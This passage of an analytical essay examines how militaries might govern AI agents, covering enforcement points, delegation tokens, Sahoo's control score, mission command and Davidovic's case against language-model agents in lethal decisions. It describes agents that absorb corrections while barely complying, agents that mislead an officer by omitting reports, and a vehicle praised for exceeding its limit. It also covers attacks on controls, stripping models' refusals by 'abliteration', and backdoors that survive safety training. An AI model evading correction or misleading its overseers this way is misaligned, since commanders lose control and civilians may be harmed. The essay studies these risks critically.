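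Engineers can also prove some things about the rules in advance. Richard and colleagues describe designs in which developers formally verify a policy before deployment, and software then checks each proposed action against it during the mission. The proof takes much more work than a check, but it is done only once. Goals in ordinary language, such as keeping the artillery sensibly supplied, are too vague for this kind of proof, so Richard and colleagues would confine the method to the outer limits of what an agent may do. For example, a developer could hope to prove that no strike order leaves the system without a valid signature.

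An enforcement point checks authority but does little to verify the facts behind a request. If a vision model labels a school bus as a rocket launcher, a request to strike the bus can satisfy every field in the table. An enforcement point also does little about an agent that only recommends targets, because the agent takes no action for it to block.

### Delegation and borrowed access

An agent that hands work to subagents must also give them some authority, and the usual rule is that it can pass on no more than it has. No subagent can then exceed the authority the commander granted, however long the chain of delegation. Without this rule, an agent barred from striking could start a subagent that was allowed to strike.

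*AgentCap* (2026) shows how software could enforce this. Each grant of authority is a signed token, and a subagent's token must be a narrower version of its parent's. The system rejects a request for wider authority as malformed. Each time a subagent tries to act, the system checks the whole chain of tokens, even if they were valid a moment earlier. It verifies every signature, confirms that each token is narrower than the one above it, and checks whether anyone has revoked any of them. Separate rules set which types of agent may delegate to which, and how many levels deep.

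A log of who delegated to whom does not enforce limits on authority. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that established web protocols can record a chain of delegation without reducing the authority passed along it. These protocols also do not account for what the agent has already done or which permitted operations become dangerous in combination.

To enforce narrowing, a computer must be able to determine which of two permissions is narrower, and *Overlaying Governance* (2026) notes that this requires an ordering of scopes. Areas and times can be compared with simple geometry and arithmetic. Target classes are harder to compare because a class that sounds like a subset of another, such as "vehicles supporting rocket launchers", could include a civilian fuel truck.

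Limits on quantity also need a count shared across agents, because checking each grant separately does not cap the total. Suppose an agent with a limit of two strikes starts five subagents and gives each the same limit. No grant exceeds the parent's limit, yet the subagents together could make ten strikes.

Even a perfect chain of grants fails if the agent's tools don't enforce it. The supply agent could reroute a convoy because its database login allowed it to, regardless of what its commander had granted.

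Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem, and it predates AI agents. The solution is for the database to require the commander's grant along with the tool's login, and to refuse anything the grant does not cover. That means changing every connected system that can cause an effect, or putting an enforcement point in front of each. In a military full of old software, this is probably the most expensive part of the proposal.

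### Runtime assurance in aviation

Aircraft engineers have used outside enforcement for years under the name runtime assurance. They let a complex controller that nobody can fully verify fly the aircraft, and pair it with a simple monitor and backup controller that they can verify. The monitor predicts the aircraft's path and switches to the backup just before the aircraft would leave a safe region. US Air Force F-16s carry a system of this type to prevent crashes into the ground, with the pilot in the role of the unverified controller. The system compares the predicted flight path with a terrain map. If the pilot, who may have blacked out, has not reacted by the last moment, it rolls the wings level and pulls up.

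The F-16 system shows that an outside check can work at machine speed and take control only when necessary. But it has two advantages that a check on a targeting agent would lack. It can rely on a map of the terrain, but no map shows which vehicles are lawful targets at a given moment. Its intervention, pulling up, is also almost always safe, whereas a munition that loses permission to strike is still in the air, carrying explosives and using up its fuel.

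*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) points out a gap in robotics between verified low-level controllers and the largely unverified layers that coordinate them. An agent in a headquarters belongs to the coordinating layer. Aviation experience therefore supports enforcing a boundary line or a fuel reserve much more than enforcing a judgment about a target.

### A sensor, a munition and a strike

The brigade's agent in the valley illustrates how Oktenli's four outcomes would work. At 0612 the agent receives a radar return that might be a launcher and proposes turning a surveillance drone toward it. The drone is inside the area, the time is inside the window, and the staff can turn the drone back, so the enforcement point lets the agent act and logs the step.

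The agent then proposes to fly a loitering munition four kilometers closer. This weapon can stay in the air while it waits for a target. Moving it harms nobody, but the shortest route crosses the circle around the clinic. The enforcement point sends the request to the fires officer, who picks a longer route that uses six more minutes of fuel.

At 0621 the drone's camera shows a launcher and the agent requests a strike. Because a strike is irreversible, the enforcement point holds the request for 40 seconds and alerts the officer. If she approves in time, the munition attacks. If she says no, or is busy with another alert, or the link drops, the request aborts when the time runs out and the munition returns to a holding area.

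Now suppose she approves after 20 seconds, and five seconds later a second vehicle pulls up and the track jumps to it. Her approval was for the first vehicle. In a second essay for the Modern War Institute (August 2026), Oktenli argues that a permission should be tied to the evidence it was based on, and should not carry over if the sensor frame, the target track or the model version changes before execution. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) extends a similar idea to test evidence, so that an agent's authority changes when that evidence no longer applies.

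Oktenli doesn't specify how long the hold should last, and a general figure would make little sense. A launcher that fires and leaves within 90 seconds allows a short hold at most, while a building allows hours. The hold guarantees that the officer approved the attack before it began, but not that she thought about it. Whether 40 seconds is enough for meaningful approval depends on how quickly people can take in a new situation.

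### Sahoo's budget and control score

In *The Controllability Trap* (March 2026), Subramanyam Sahoo, a fellow at the Cambridge AI Safety Hub, goes further than Oktenli in one respect by trying to measure how much control a commander has at each moment. The framework starts from ways that agents can escape control without obviously disobeying an order. An agent may accept a correction and then replan so that its behavior hardly changes, or take many small steps that together cannot be undone.

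To limit the cumulative effect of small steps, Sahoo proposes an irreversibility budget. Each tool call gets a score from 0 (such as a database query) to 1 (transmitting a weapons release). The system adds up the scores, and when the total reaches a budget set by the commander, the agent must pause until a human authorizes it to continue. A group of agents also has a collective budget, which tracks their combined total in a way that narrowing permissions cannot.

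The remaining budget is one of six measures in a Control Quality Score. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and the one for the budget is 1 minus the share already used. The score equals the lowest of the six, on the reasoning that control is only as good as its weakest part. It determines how freely the agents may act.

| Score | Level | What the agents may do |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | Normal | Continue the mission under routine monitoring |
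| 0.6 to 0.8 | Elevated | Continue, with more checkpoints and more test commands |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Restricted | Take reversible actions only, with the budget frozen |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Minimal | Protect themselves and hold position, with human approval for each action |
| Below 0.2 | Safe state | Carry out a preset behavior, such as returning to base |

The test commands are small corrections, such as turning a secondary sensor slightly, and the agent must not be able to tell them apart from ordinary orders. An agent that starts to ignore them may later ignore an important order. As in Oktenli's proposal, the restrictions operate outside the agent, so it can't reason its way around them.

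Sahoo illustrates the framework with eight drones watching a contested river crossing. Each has a budget of 5.0, and the collective budget is 25.0. After 23 minutes an enemy feeds in false sensor data that suggests a high-value target nearby, and three drones adopt the false belief. At 28 minutes the commander tells all the drones to disregard it. Two of the three comply. The other acknowledges the order but moves only 40 percent of its sensor time away from the false target. At 33 minutes the commander resets that drone's contested beliefs to neutral and has it rebuild them from sources the operator has verified.

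| Measure | Start | 23 min | 28 min | 33 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's reading of orders matches their meaning | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Corrections change behavior | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Agent's beliefs match the operator's | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Irreversibility budget remaining | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Time since the last checkpoint | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
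| Share of drones responsive and consistent | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **Control Quality Score (lowest value)** | **0.92** | **0.64** | **0.58** | **0.71** |

At 45 minutes the drones complete a scheduled checkpoint, the commander verifies their states, and the score rises to 0.86, which returns them to Normal.

### Whether the numbers work

The figures are illustrative, and Sahoo acknowledges that the measures still need calibration. But the example should still follow the framework's own formulas, and its final step does not. At 33 minutes, the lowest measure is the remaining budget, which is 0.71. The amount used is a running sum of scores that are never negative, so it can't go down. If the budget is fixed, the remaining share can't rise above 0.71 again, and neither can the overall score. The drones should therefore have stayed at Elevated for the rest of the mission.

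Replenishing the budget would solve this, and Sahoo's appendix lets commanders authorize it, but the scenario doesn't mention any replenishment. With one drone's budget of 5.0, a remaining share of 0.71 means that 1.45 has been used. To reach 0.86, the commander would have to raise the budget to about 10.4 or cancel more than half of what the drone had used. Either would be a serious decision about how much irreversible action to allow, but the example doesn't discuss it, as if it were part of a routine checkpoint.

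The budget also takes effect much earlier than its definition suggests. An agent is supposed to pause when it has spent its whole budget, but once it has spent more than 40 percent, the remaining share falls below 0.6, which drops the score to Restricted and freezes the budget. A drone with a budget of 5.0 could make two weapons releases, at 1.0 each, and stay at Elevated. A third would lower the remaining share to 0.4 and freeze the budget with 2.0 unspent. The drone could never reach the official pause, or even the dashboard alert for this measure, which triggers below 0.3. Treating the budget as a separate hard stop, outside the combined score, would remove both problems.

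Another limitation is that a budget only caps the cumulative total, so on its own it would allow the first of those two weapons releases, which would use one-fifth of the day's allowance. It has to be combined with a rule like Oktenli's that every strike needs its own approval.

There are also smaller errors. The implied target for the correction ratio changes from 1.0 at the start, where a ratio of 0.92 gives a measure of 0.92, to 0.6 at 28 minutes, where a ratio of 0.4 gives 0.67. It returns to 1.0 five minutes later. If the target had stayed at 1.0, the score at 28 minutes would have been 0.40, on the very edge of Minimal, instead of 0.58. The share of consistent drones also stays at 1.00 while one of the eight is not following its orders, although the formula would give 0.875.

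Sahoo's score is the lowest value, so it reflects only the worst problem, not how many others there are. It would have been the same 0.58 if the drone had obeyed perfectly. It therefore did not capture the combined effect of distorted beliefs and an absorbed correction, contrary to Sahoo's claim.

Measuring these quantities during a mission is harder than the arithmetic, and may not be possible. To measure the gap in beliefs, the operator has to state a numerical confidence for every key assessment, which few officers do in the middle of a mission. Measuring how closely the agent's reading of an order matches its meaning requires a function that calculates the distance between two meanings, which Sahoo leaves to later work. The budget is the most practical part, since it needs only a scored list of tools and a counter.

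### Lost links, jamming and attacks on the enforcement point

Holding an action until a person approves it works only if that person can be reached. The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* argues that human-in-the-loop control needs a communications link, time to decide and an operator with attention to spare, and that the war in Ukraine has undermined all three. It proposes that commanders authorize actions earlier, by tying levels of autonomy to systems with certified capabilities and to time-limited areas of the battlefield that they have classified by risk.

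An enforcement point on board the munition could apply such a map without any link. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes similar civilian token formats for delegation, which let an agent create a narrower token for a subagent without contacting the original issuer. But without a link, the munition can't receive a cancellation either. If a column of refugees enters the valley at 0630, the commander can revoke the grant at headquarters, but the munition will still treat the grant as valid. *AgentCap* requires a revocation check at every step, which would prevent this, but only by stopping the munition whenever it lost contact. A short expiry is a compromise, and setting its length means deciding how to divide the risk between the refugees and the soldiers whom the launcher is shelling.

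Once an enemy learns that weapons stand down when their data is bad or their link is lost, it has a reason to jam continuously for protection. Oktenli answers this objection in his August essay, arguing that the enemy is jamming anyway and that leaving a weapon with full authority when its evidence has degraded "simply converts uncertainty into permission." He wants designers to decide in advance what a weapon may still do in that state. It might lose permission to strike but continue to navigate, track and relay data. Some classes of target might stay eligible if several independent sensors on board agree. He is convincing about safety but concedes some military disadvantage, since a launcher under effective jamming may survive an attack that a less restricted weapon would have carried out.

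If a weapon regains full permission as soon as one reading looks good, an enemy can switch its jammer off for a few seconds and let the weapon regain the right to fire on a false picture. Oktenli therefore wants permissions to shrink at once but return slowly, after evidence has stayed good for some time or an operator has confirmed it. He also wants testers to plot a weapon's permissions over time while they jam it, which Pentagon test procedures do not yet explicitly require.

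Slow recovery makes it harder to trick a weapon into firing, but it also makes it easier to stop the weapon from firing at all, a drawback Oktenli doesn't dwell on. If a weapon needs 60 seconds of clean data before it may fire again, a burst of interference every 50 seconds keeps it disarmed indefinitely. Oktenli does note that intermittent jamming can be cheaper than continuous jamming and harder to locate. The tradeoff is usually worthwhile near a town, but it could be fatal when a gun is defending a ship against missiles, so Oktenli wants different recovery rules for different missions.

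Sahoo calls attacks on the controls themselves "denial of governance." An enemy could feed in odd data to lower the Control Quality Score, fake evidence that a good sensor is compromised so that the commander erases correct beliefs, or make healthy drones look erratic so that the system isolates them. Because the score is the lowest of six measures, the enemy has to lower only one. Sahoo suggests keeping the thresholds secret and varying them at random within approved ranges. This would make the system harder to predict for both the enemy and the commander, who has to plan around it.

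An adversary could exploit the enforcement point by stealing keys as well as by disrupting it. Someone who steals a commander's signing key can issue authorizations that pass every check. The agents would carry them out, and a complete record would show that she approved them. Running the check on separate hardware protects it from someone who persuades the model, but not from someone with a stolen key. A headquarters would have to guard its keys as closely as launch codes while still letting a tired officer use one within 40 seconds.

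## The view that agents should be commanded like subordinates

An authorization record lists a commander's limits field by field, so it cannot cover events that its writer did not foresee. Armies already had this problem when commanding people, and most Western armies adopted mission command, in which a commander states what to achieve and why, sets limits, and leaves the means to subordinates. Several military writers now want commanders to direct AI agents in the same way.

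### Mission command

The idea goes back about 150 years to the Prussian army, which called it *Auftragstaktik*, or mission-type tactics. It is now NATO's overarching command philosophy. American, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand forces also profess it, though armies differ in how they practice it, according to the review of the doctrine in *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026).

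Under mission command, an order is based on the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose, method and end state. Suppose a captain has orders to hold a bridge until noon so that a brigade can cross the river, and at nine o'clock artillery destroys the bridge. Her task is now impossible, but because she knows its purpose, she can look for a ford and secure that instead. Soldiers call this disciplined initiative, which means acting without new orders but within the commander's intent. It requires the captain to trust that her superior will back a reasonable decision, and her superior to trust that she will make one.

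### The case for extending it to machines

Mission command seems to suit agents because they already work from goals. The practical argument is that a machine with delegated authority can keep operating when an enemy jams its link to the commander. Hepworth and colleagues add that waiting for approval loses the speed that makes autonomy attractive, and that armed forces already assign responsibility through command.

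In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Nichols (2026), a US Air Force cyber officer writing in a personal capacity, makes the argument most bluntly. He objects to a Pentagon recruiting-style poster that urges staff to "use" AI, because he thinks AI should be commanded like a force rather than used like a tool. He wants units to run models on hardware they control, since an agent that depends on a vendor's servers stops working when the enemy cuts the connection or the vendor ends up in a dispute with the government.

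### Meaningful human command

Hepworth and colleagues in Australia propose replacing "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command." S. K. Devitt had introduced the new term in 2023 in a narrower sense, to mean instructions written in advance for a range of scenarios and modeled on the directives patients leave about their medical care.

Definitions of meaningful human control usually require trained operators, a real chance to intervene, extensive testing and a framework for accountability. Hepworth and colleagues keep the training, testing and accountability but drop the expectation that an operator can always step in, so the disagreement is narrower than the change of name suggests.

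In this model, the commander delegates authority by stating intent in a form the machine can process. The machine acts on its own within that intent and may delegate parts of the mission to other machines. The controls belong to the whole team of people and machines instead of a single operator with an override button. They include the constraints designers build in, the behavior testers certify, the training commanders do with the machine, and the reports it sends back.

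Hepworth and colleagues place accountability with the military unit. They argue that autonomous machines create no accountability gap because a chain of human decisions always leads to their deployment. They say the commander keeps ultimate authority over the mission, but they don't explain how the unit would divide responsibility between the commander and others, such as the official who certified the machine.

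A fictional evacuation illustrates the model. A soldier needs surgery, and enemy air defenses keep aircraft away, so the commander gives the job to an uncrewed ground vehicle. The commander chooses a route partly under tree cover from three options. The vehicle must put concealment ahead of speed and report any unusual exposure to detection. If leaving the route adds more than 5 percent to the travel time, the commander's instruction is to "notify me with a recommendation."

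Dust on the trail makes the vehicle easier to see, so it slows down, which adds 2 to 3 percent. Then a fallen tree blocks the way, and the detour adds 7 percent. The vehicle tries to ask for guidance, but the message fails. It takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves after learning of it.

Hepworth and colleagues count this as a success, because the vehicle relaxed a constraint to serve the purpose of the mission, as a good subordinate would. They treat the 5 percent as a limit that the vehicle exceeded. But the order only required the vehicle to notify the commander, which it tried to do. Even in an example written to show clear intent, one short sentence can be read two ways, and the vehicle exceeded its authority under only one of them.

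Oktenli wants an enforcement point to shrink an agent's authority when its link fails, but in the evacuation example that authority grows. This is easy to accept when the casualty is stable and a wrong guess would lose only a few minutes. But suppose a munition has orders to stay inside a valley, and the launcher it is hunting drives 400 meters past the boundary while the radio is jammed. The munition would have to cross the boundary to serve the purpose of its orders, and an enemy with a jammer could choose when the weapon's limits loosen. Hepworth and colleagues want their model to cover all military AI and say that legal and ethical guardrails must apply, but they give no method for marking which limits a machine may relax and which it may never relax.

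Hepworth and colleagues also use the evacuation to revise an earlier assessment of how far mission command suits machines. In 2020 R. J. Bunker judged that machines can accept risk, cannot share in mutual trust, and only partly fit four other principles: shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative. Hepworth and colleagues now judge that machines fit all four, with qualifications on understanding and initiative. They cite recent progress in AI, but a fictional vehicle is weak evidence for the change. The evidence is weakest for shared understanding, since they acknowledge that researchers have neither defined nor measured the machine's side of it.

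### Synthesized Command and Control

In *Synthesized Command & Control*, an essay for Breaking Defense, Elise Annett and James Giordano (2026) of the National Defense University call the usual position, that no machine may use lethal force without human approval, "as obvious as it is wrong." They argue that by the time a person is asked to approve an attack, the machine may already have positioned forces and ranked targets, which limits the person's options. Requiring approval at every earlier step would restore those options but lose the speed of automation. They would therefore build the commander's intent into the software before the mission, so that human choices constrain the automated ones from the start.

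The model treats an agent's behavior as a spectrum, A(f), where the frequency f is how quickly a component changes. Slow components include the commander's intent, policy limits and long-term objectives, while fast ones are reactions to local conditions. A weighting function, W(f), adjusts the strength of each component in A(f) to give the system's actual behavior, S(f), much as an audio equalizer adjusts bass and treble. A commander working near a town might weight slow components at 1 and fast ones at 0.2 so that the agent sticks closely to the plan.

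So far this is closer to a metaphor than a design. Annett and Giordano don't explain how to convert an agent's database queries and tool calls into frequencies, or how a staff would choose the weights. The caption to their diagram also defines the symbols differently, with f as variation in operational conditions and S(f) as the supervisory constraints, which are an input rather than the result. They are still developing the mathematics using fuzzy logic, in which a statement such as "the risk is high" can be partly true, so that control could shift gradually between person and machine.

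A finished version of the scheme would still have trouble enforcing prohibitions. A lower weight makes a class of behavior weaker, but a rule against striking a hospital has to hold every time. A weight of zero would block a whole band of behavior, including fast reactions the commander wants. Slow drift toward the wrong objective would also be a problem, because it happens at the low frequencies the scheme is designed to preserve.

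A month earlier, *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) described the same model in more familiar terms, with mandatory human checkpoints at set escalation thresholds, transparent outputs and auditable decision logs. The later essay does not mention the checkpoints, but the two versions are compatible and would work better together. Early constraints could improve the options, and people at the checkpoints could catch problems the constraints did not prevent.

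### Nichols's pilot units and the Senate's robot command

Nichols is the most specific about immediate steps. He would give about six officers an agentic unit each for a year, with real missions. Each unit would have ten people: a commander, a deputy, a mission commander, a technical certifying officer, a lawyer and five noncommissioned officers. Agents would do everything else. The units would begin with intelligence and cyber operations, then move to other non-kinetic work, but would not use kinetic force. They would record every model version, mission order, agent tasking and human intervention.

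His evidence comes from agents he has run as a hobby in his basement since 2023. There are now dozens of them, and they search for underpriced AI hardware. He acknowledges that "nobody audits me but me" and that he loses only his own money when the agents fail.

The proposals leave different amounts of work to whoever would put them into practice.

| Proposal | What a headquarters would need | What is specified | What is only named |
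|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human command | Certified machines, commanders who have trained with them, and orders a machine can process | The division between purpose and means, and a sample order with reporting triggers | The encoding of intent, a measure of machine understanding, and the division of accountability |
| Synthesized Command and Control | Staff who turn intent into constraints before a mission and recalibrate them | Five levels of autonomy, with the human role at each | The weights, the escalation thresholds and the method of validation |
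| Nichols's pilot units | Ten people per unit, models the unit can run itself, and mission-specific tests | The posts, the first missions and the records to keep | The pass marks, and the method of giving agents intent |

Nichols also sees Congress moving toward a command structure for autonomous systems. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18 to 9 for a defense bill whose section 917 provides for a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command under a four-star officer. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the provision as a mandate. But the committee's own summary uses the word "permitting," and Senator Tim Kaine called the measure "permissive, not mandatory" in Defense One's *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (2026).

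The provision was still a proposal in late November 2026. The House passed its version of the defense bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reports that committee leaders from both chambers were still negotiating a final text after Thanksgiving. The Pentagon is going ahead with its own Autonomous Warfare Command and plans to send the president a nominee to lead it by 7 January 2027. If Congress does not legislate, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary," according to the planning memorandum that Vincent obtained.

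Neither command would make a machine anyone's subordinate. The Senate's draft makes its command responsible for generating forces, joint training, interoperability, doctrine, and the use of robots through other commands, and people would do all of that work. Nichols points out that it excludes autonomous cyber, one of the fields where he wants to begin. MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms* reports another provision, closer to his subject, that directs the creation of a department-wide ecosystem for deploying agentic AI.

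### How far an agent resembles a subordinate

Before a mission, a commander can ask a subordinate to explain the plan back, which soldiers call a back brief. The evacuation vehicle gives one by repeating its route and constraints. A captain's back brief helps her commander predict how she will act if the plan fails, because the two share years of training. A model can repeat "5 percent" correctly and still respond unpredictably to a blocked track and a dead radio. But a staff can run an agent through that exact situation 500 times in simulation and count how often it makes each choice, which would be impractical with a captain.

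Questioning an agent afterwards is less satisfying than questioning a human subordinate. Annett and Giordano (2025) argue in *The Agentic Database and Military Command* that tracing an output to its data shows which inputs mattered, but does not explain why the action was justified. They are right about justification, but many inquiries also need to establish what a unit knew and when, and a complete log could show that better than a tired officer's memory.

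A commander also can't rely on an agent's record as she would on an officer's. She can safely assume that an officer who plans amphibious landings can read a map, but she can't make that kind of assumption about an agent. Nichols would certify agents task by task because their abilities are so uneven. He cites results from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models on tasks of varying length. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task six times out of six, but failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved.

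A flaw in a model can appear in every agent that runs on it, while one soldier's bad day, as Nichols notes, doesn't spread to a thousand others. He replies that a unit in control of its own models can retrain every copy once it finds the flaw, but the flaw may be hard to find. Nichols cites an Anthropic experiment in which planted hidden behavior survived safety training, and he would use foreign models only where the unit could survive one such failure.

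Trust may also grow for bad reasons. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant because of a quirk in its reward function, while the soldiers conclude that it has bonded with him. Hepworth and colleagues still suggest giving robots the equivalent of a rank to symbolize what each is fit to do, which would probably encourage the same mistake. Nichols, though enthusiastic, wants to wait before making a robot a corporal.

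Punishment has no real equivalent for an AI agent. A commander can withdraw an agent from a mission, but it "has no career to end," Nichols writes, and in law it has no guilty mind. He concludes that a commander who delegates authority to agents remains answerable for what they do, whatever a court might later decide about her criminal liability. The threat of punishment also makes people careful before anything goes wrong. A captain who knows she could lose her command has a reason to check the map again, while an agent's caution has to come from its training or the limits on its tools.

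The analogy is weakest on unlawful orders, which soldiers have a duty to refuse when the illegality is clear. Commercial models do refuse some requests, but Nichols says vendors build in these refusals to limit their liability or to follow a foreign government's rules. He removes them from his own models by "abliteration", which strips out a model's trained tendency to refuse. For military use, he would have engineers train the models on the law of war and certifying officials test them before release. That might produce better refusals than a vendor's. But a captain's refusal protects against a bad order partly because her superiors can't remove her ability to refuse, as they can with an agent.

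### Whether stated intent binds an agent

The risk that an agent will misread intent is not a decisive objection, because captains misread it too. But a captain has training, a shared culture and a career at stake to help fill in what the words "so that the brigade can cross" leave unsaid. A language-model agent receives those words as text, along with everything else in its input, and the text itself can't stop the agent from making a tool call.

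Advocates of this view disagree about what counts as disobedience, so an act that some would commend could lead others to shut the agent down. In their 2025 essay, Annett and Giordano use the phrase "insubordination by algorithm" for a system that exceeds its commander's intent by doing something nobody programmed or anticipated. Hepworth and colleagues praise the evacuation vehicle for disciplined initiative, while noting that nobody had programmed it for its particular detour.

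Hepworth and colleagues address the problem of interpretation without trying to predict each action. They would shape the machine's choices through built-in constraints and preferences, certify it within set bounds, and let the commander develop confidence from how it performs. Annett and Giordano would put the constraints into the software before it forms any options. Nichols trusts his agents because he can limit the damage with guardrails, kill switches and restrictions on their tools.

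These replies are sensible, but in each of them something other than the stated intent constrains the agent, and Nichols's tool restrictions come close to an enforcement point. Intent is still useful within such limits because it helps an agent choose between permitted actions that no one ranked in advance. The commander would also have to say which limits the purpose can override. An evacuation vehicle might be allowed to take 7 percent longer if its radio fails, while a munition that lost its radio would still have to stay inside the valley.

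## The view that language-model agents should stay out of lethal decisions

*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (Davidovic, 2026) treats the ability to work out what an order means when circumstances change as a reason to keep some agents away from lethal force. Writers who want to command agents like subordinates value that ability, but Jovana Davidovic, a senior researcher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, argues that once a language model decides what an instruction means and what to do next, the software has already made the judgment that governments want from a person, and an officer's approval at the end doesn't change that.

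### Davidovic's argument

Davidovic's claim covers only military AI agents whose orchestrator, the part that plans the steps and decides when to consult a person, itself runs on a language model. She objects to using them in data fusion (combining sensor data and reports into one picture), intelligence analysis and battle management, where the result may be a strike.

Her running example is an imagined version of Lattice, a battle-management platform from the defense company Anduril, with a language model at its center. She notes that no public evidence shows the real Lattice works this way. She expects such systems soon for circumstantial but reasonable reasons, which include the Pentagon's January strategy, a $100 million Pentagon prize for software that lets people direct autonomous vehicles in plain language, and the use of language models in the Iran war, which came to light partly through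 Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

Older fusion software looks for things someone told it to look for, such as a vehicle crossing a perimeter. An agent could also answer questions that nobody foresaw. If a commander says in the middle of an operation that one of several trucks may be carrying a hostage and asks which, the agent could search every feed, notice that three cameras caught a patch of blue matching the hostage's clothes, and give a probable answer with its reasons. Davidovic attributes this flexibility to four features and argues that each also takes work away from people.

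| Feature | What the agent can do | What people stop doing |
|---|---|---|
| Initiative | Unsure about a target, it sends another sensor without asking anyone. | Deciding when the evidence is good enough and when to consult a person |
| Interpretation | It compares drone video of four vehicles with a patrol's report of a small convoy, and treats the mismatch as significant. | Deciding what conflicting evidence means |
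| Goal-directed behavior | Told to keep air superiority over a sector, it sets subgoals and reorders them when a new radar track appears. | Turning a commander's intent into priorities |
| Dynamic memory | It rates a quiet sector as dangerous because a similar pattern once preceded an ambush. | Choosing the background against which to read new evidence |

Her argument then runs as follows:

1. A justified use of AI in the kill chain requires some form of human judgment.
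2. That judgment counts only if it forms part of an ordinary explanation of the outcome, the sort of answer people would give first if someone asked why the strike hit this target.
3. Data fusion and intelligence analysis largely determine why a strike hits one target rather than another.
4. When language-model agents do this work, they supply the initiative and the interpretation.
5. Human judgment therefore drops out of the explanation, and the use fails the requirement.

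Most governments accept that some human judgment is necessary, though Davidovic admits that they disagree about what it involves. Requiring that judgment to help explain the outcome is a stricter demand, because an officer's approval can be necessary for a strike without explaining it, just as a working computer is necessary for a bank transfer but doesn't explain why anyone sent the money.

The argument is weakest where it moves from saying that agents sift the data to saying that they wholly explain what gets hit. Someone still chose the operation, the area and the rules of engagement, and Davidovic counts the intentions behind a mission as one of the two main factors that determine what gets hit. She replies that the agents also process these intentions, by breaking them into subgoals. This reply, and therefore her conclusion, is stronger when the order is vaguer. It is convincing for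 an order to keep air superiority over a sector, but much less so for an order to find rocket launchers in one valley before ten o'clock, which leaves the agents little to reinterpret.

She accepts that some agents remain compatible with human control but doesn't list them. Her objection doesn't apply to agents that write code or check procurement paperwork, because they work outside the kill chain. She also thinks that human involvement can reduce the risks of object-recognition software that picks targets for one-way attack drones. She is therefore easier on a drone that finds its own target than on an agent that never fires a weapon. The difference is that a person can learn what the drone's software looks for and decide where to release it, but nobody can say beforehand what the agent will treat as relevant.

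Davidovic expects no early remedy because the risk comes from the features that make the agents useful. Removing their initiative and interpretation would return an army to the older software. She also thinks real-time supervision wouldn't work. An agent takes too many steps, and because it draws on its memory, a supervisor who sees something strange can't tell whether the choice is a mistake or based on information the supervisor lacks.

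Davidovic adds that even where programmers write explicit rules for consulting a human, a language model would interpret them. This claim is too strong, because an enforcement point of the kind Oktenli proposes runs outside the model, and Davidovic's own recommendations include parts of the orchestration layer that no language model interprets. However, an enforcement point blocks actions, and many of the agents that worry Davidovic produce maps and lists instead.

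M. L. Cummings, whom Davidovic cites, argued in 2025 for prohibiting generative AI in any form of weapon control. Davidovic considers a ban on the uses she criticizes unrealistic, though she concludes that armed forces can't justify them for the foreseeable future. She wants governments to stop treating human judgment as the main safeguard where it can't work, which she calls "window-dressing," and to work instead on new test methods, oversight tools and limits on how far human judgment may be from the outcome.

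### How an omission can settle a decision

Davidovic uses an analogy to answer the possible defense that a human still makes the final choice when such agents are used. A police officer tells a prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene and that the suspect owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that gives the suspect an alibi. The prosecutor charges an innocent man in good faith. What the officer left out explains the charge much better than the fact that the prosecutor signed the papers.

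An agent might assemble evidence from radio intercepts, vehicle tracks and drone video that a warehouse is a command post. It also has a patrol's report that families moved into the ground floor two days ago, but it gives the report little weight because that patrol has been wrong before, and leaves it out of the summary. The officer checks every item on her screen, finds them all accurate and approves the strike. She could have refused at any point, and would have if she had seen the report, so the agent's omission determined the outcome.

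Ranking can have the same effect even when the agent omits nothing. If an agent lists 40 candidates and the officer has time to study only five, the order of the list determines which 35 she never considers. Labels can also influence her decision, since "probable launcher" and "truck, type unconfirmed" can describe the same vehicle. Annett and Giordano share this concern about ranking and framing. They also describe a feedback loop in which the systems that informed a decision filter the reports of its effects. In the warehouse case, an agent that still rates the patrol's reports as unreliable might leave the families out of the damage assessment as well.

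Human approval therefore protects better against a mistake visible on the screen than against a missing fact. The officer can still refuse when the evidence looks weak, so an agent can't force a strike, though it can mislead her into approving one. People also tend to defer to automated recommendations, but even a perfectly skeptical officer could make the mistake in the warehouse example if she had no reason to suspect that a report was missing.

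Human analysts also leave things out, and no commander reads every intercept. But when an analyst leaves out a report, a person has judged that it didn't matter. An investigator can ask him why, and his superiors can discipline him if the reason was bad. An agent's omission may be logged, but no person made that judgment.

### Meaningful human control and the American wording

Campaigners and many governments call the human judgment they demand "meaningful human control." Human Rights Watch (2021) proposed a treaty based on this idea. The treaty would prohibit autonomous weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control, prohibit those that target people, and require such control over all others.

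The word "meaningful" excludes control that is only nominal. *Agentic warfare and the role of the human*, published in 2025 by the Canadian peace organization Project Ploughshares, asks whether control is meaningful when a person supervises a fleet of drones but can't intervene in real time, or when an operator approves a targeting decision from a neural network whose reasoning she can't follow. The second case is close to the position of an officer working from an agent's recommendations.

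The words "meaningful" and "control" each set a stricter standard than the "appropriate levels of human judgment" in Directive 3000.09. "Control" suggests a continuing ability to affect what the weapon does, beyond a single judgment before activation, and "meaningful" implies a minimum that a system can fail to meet.

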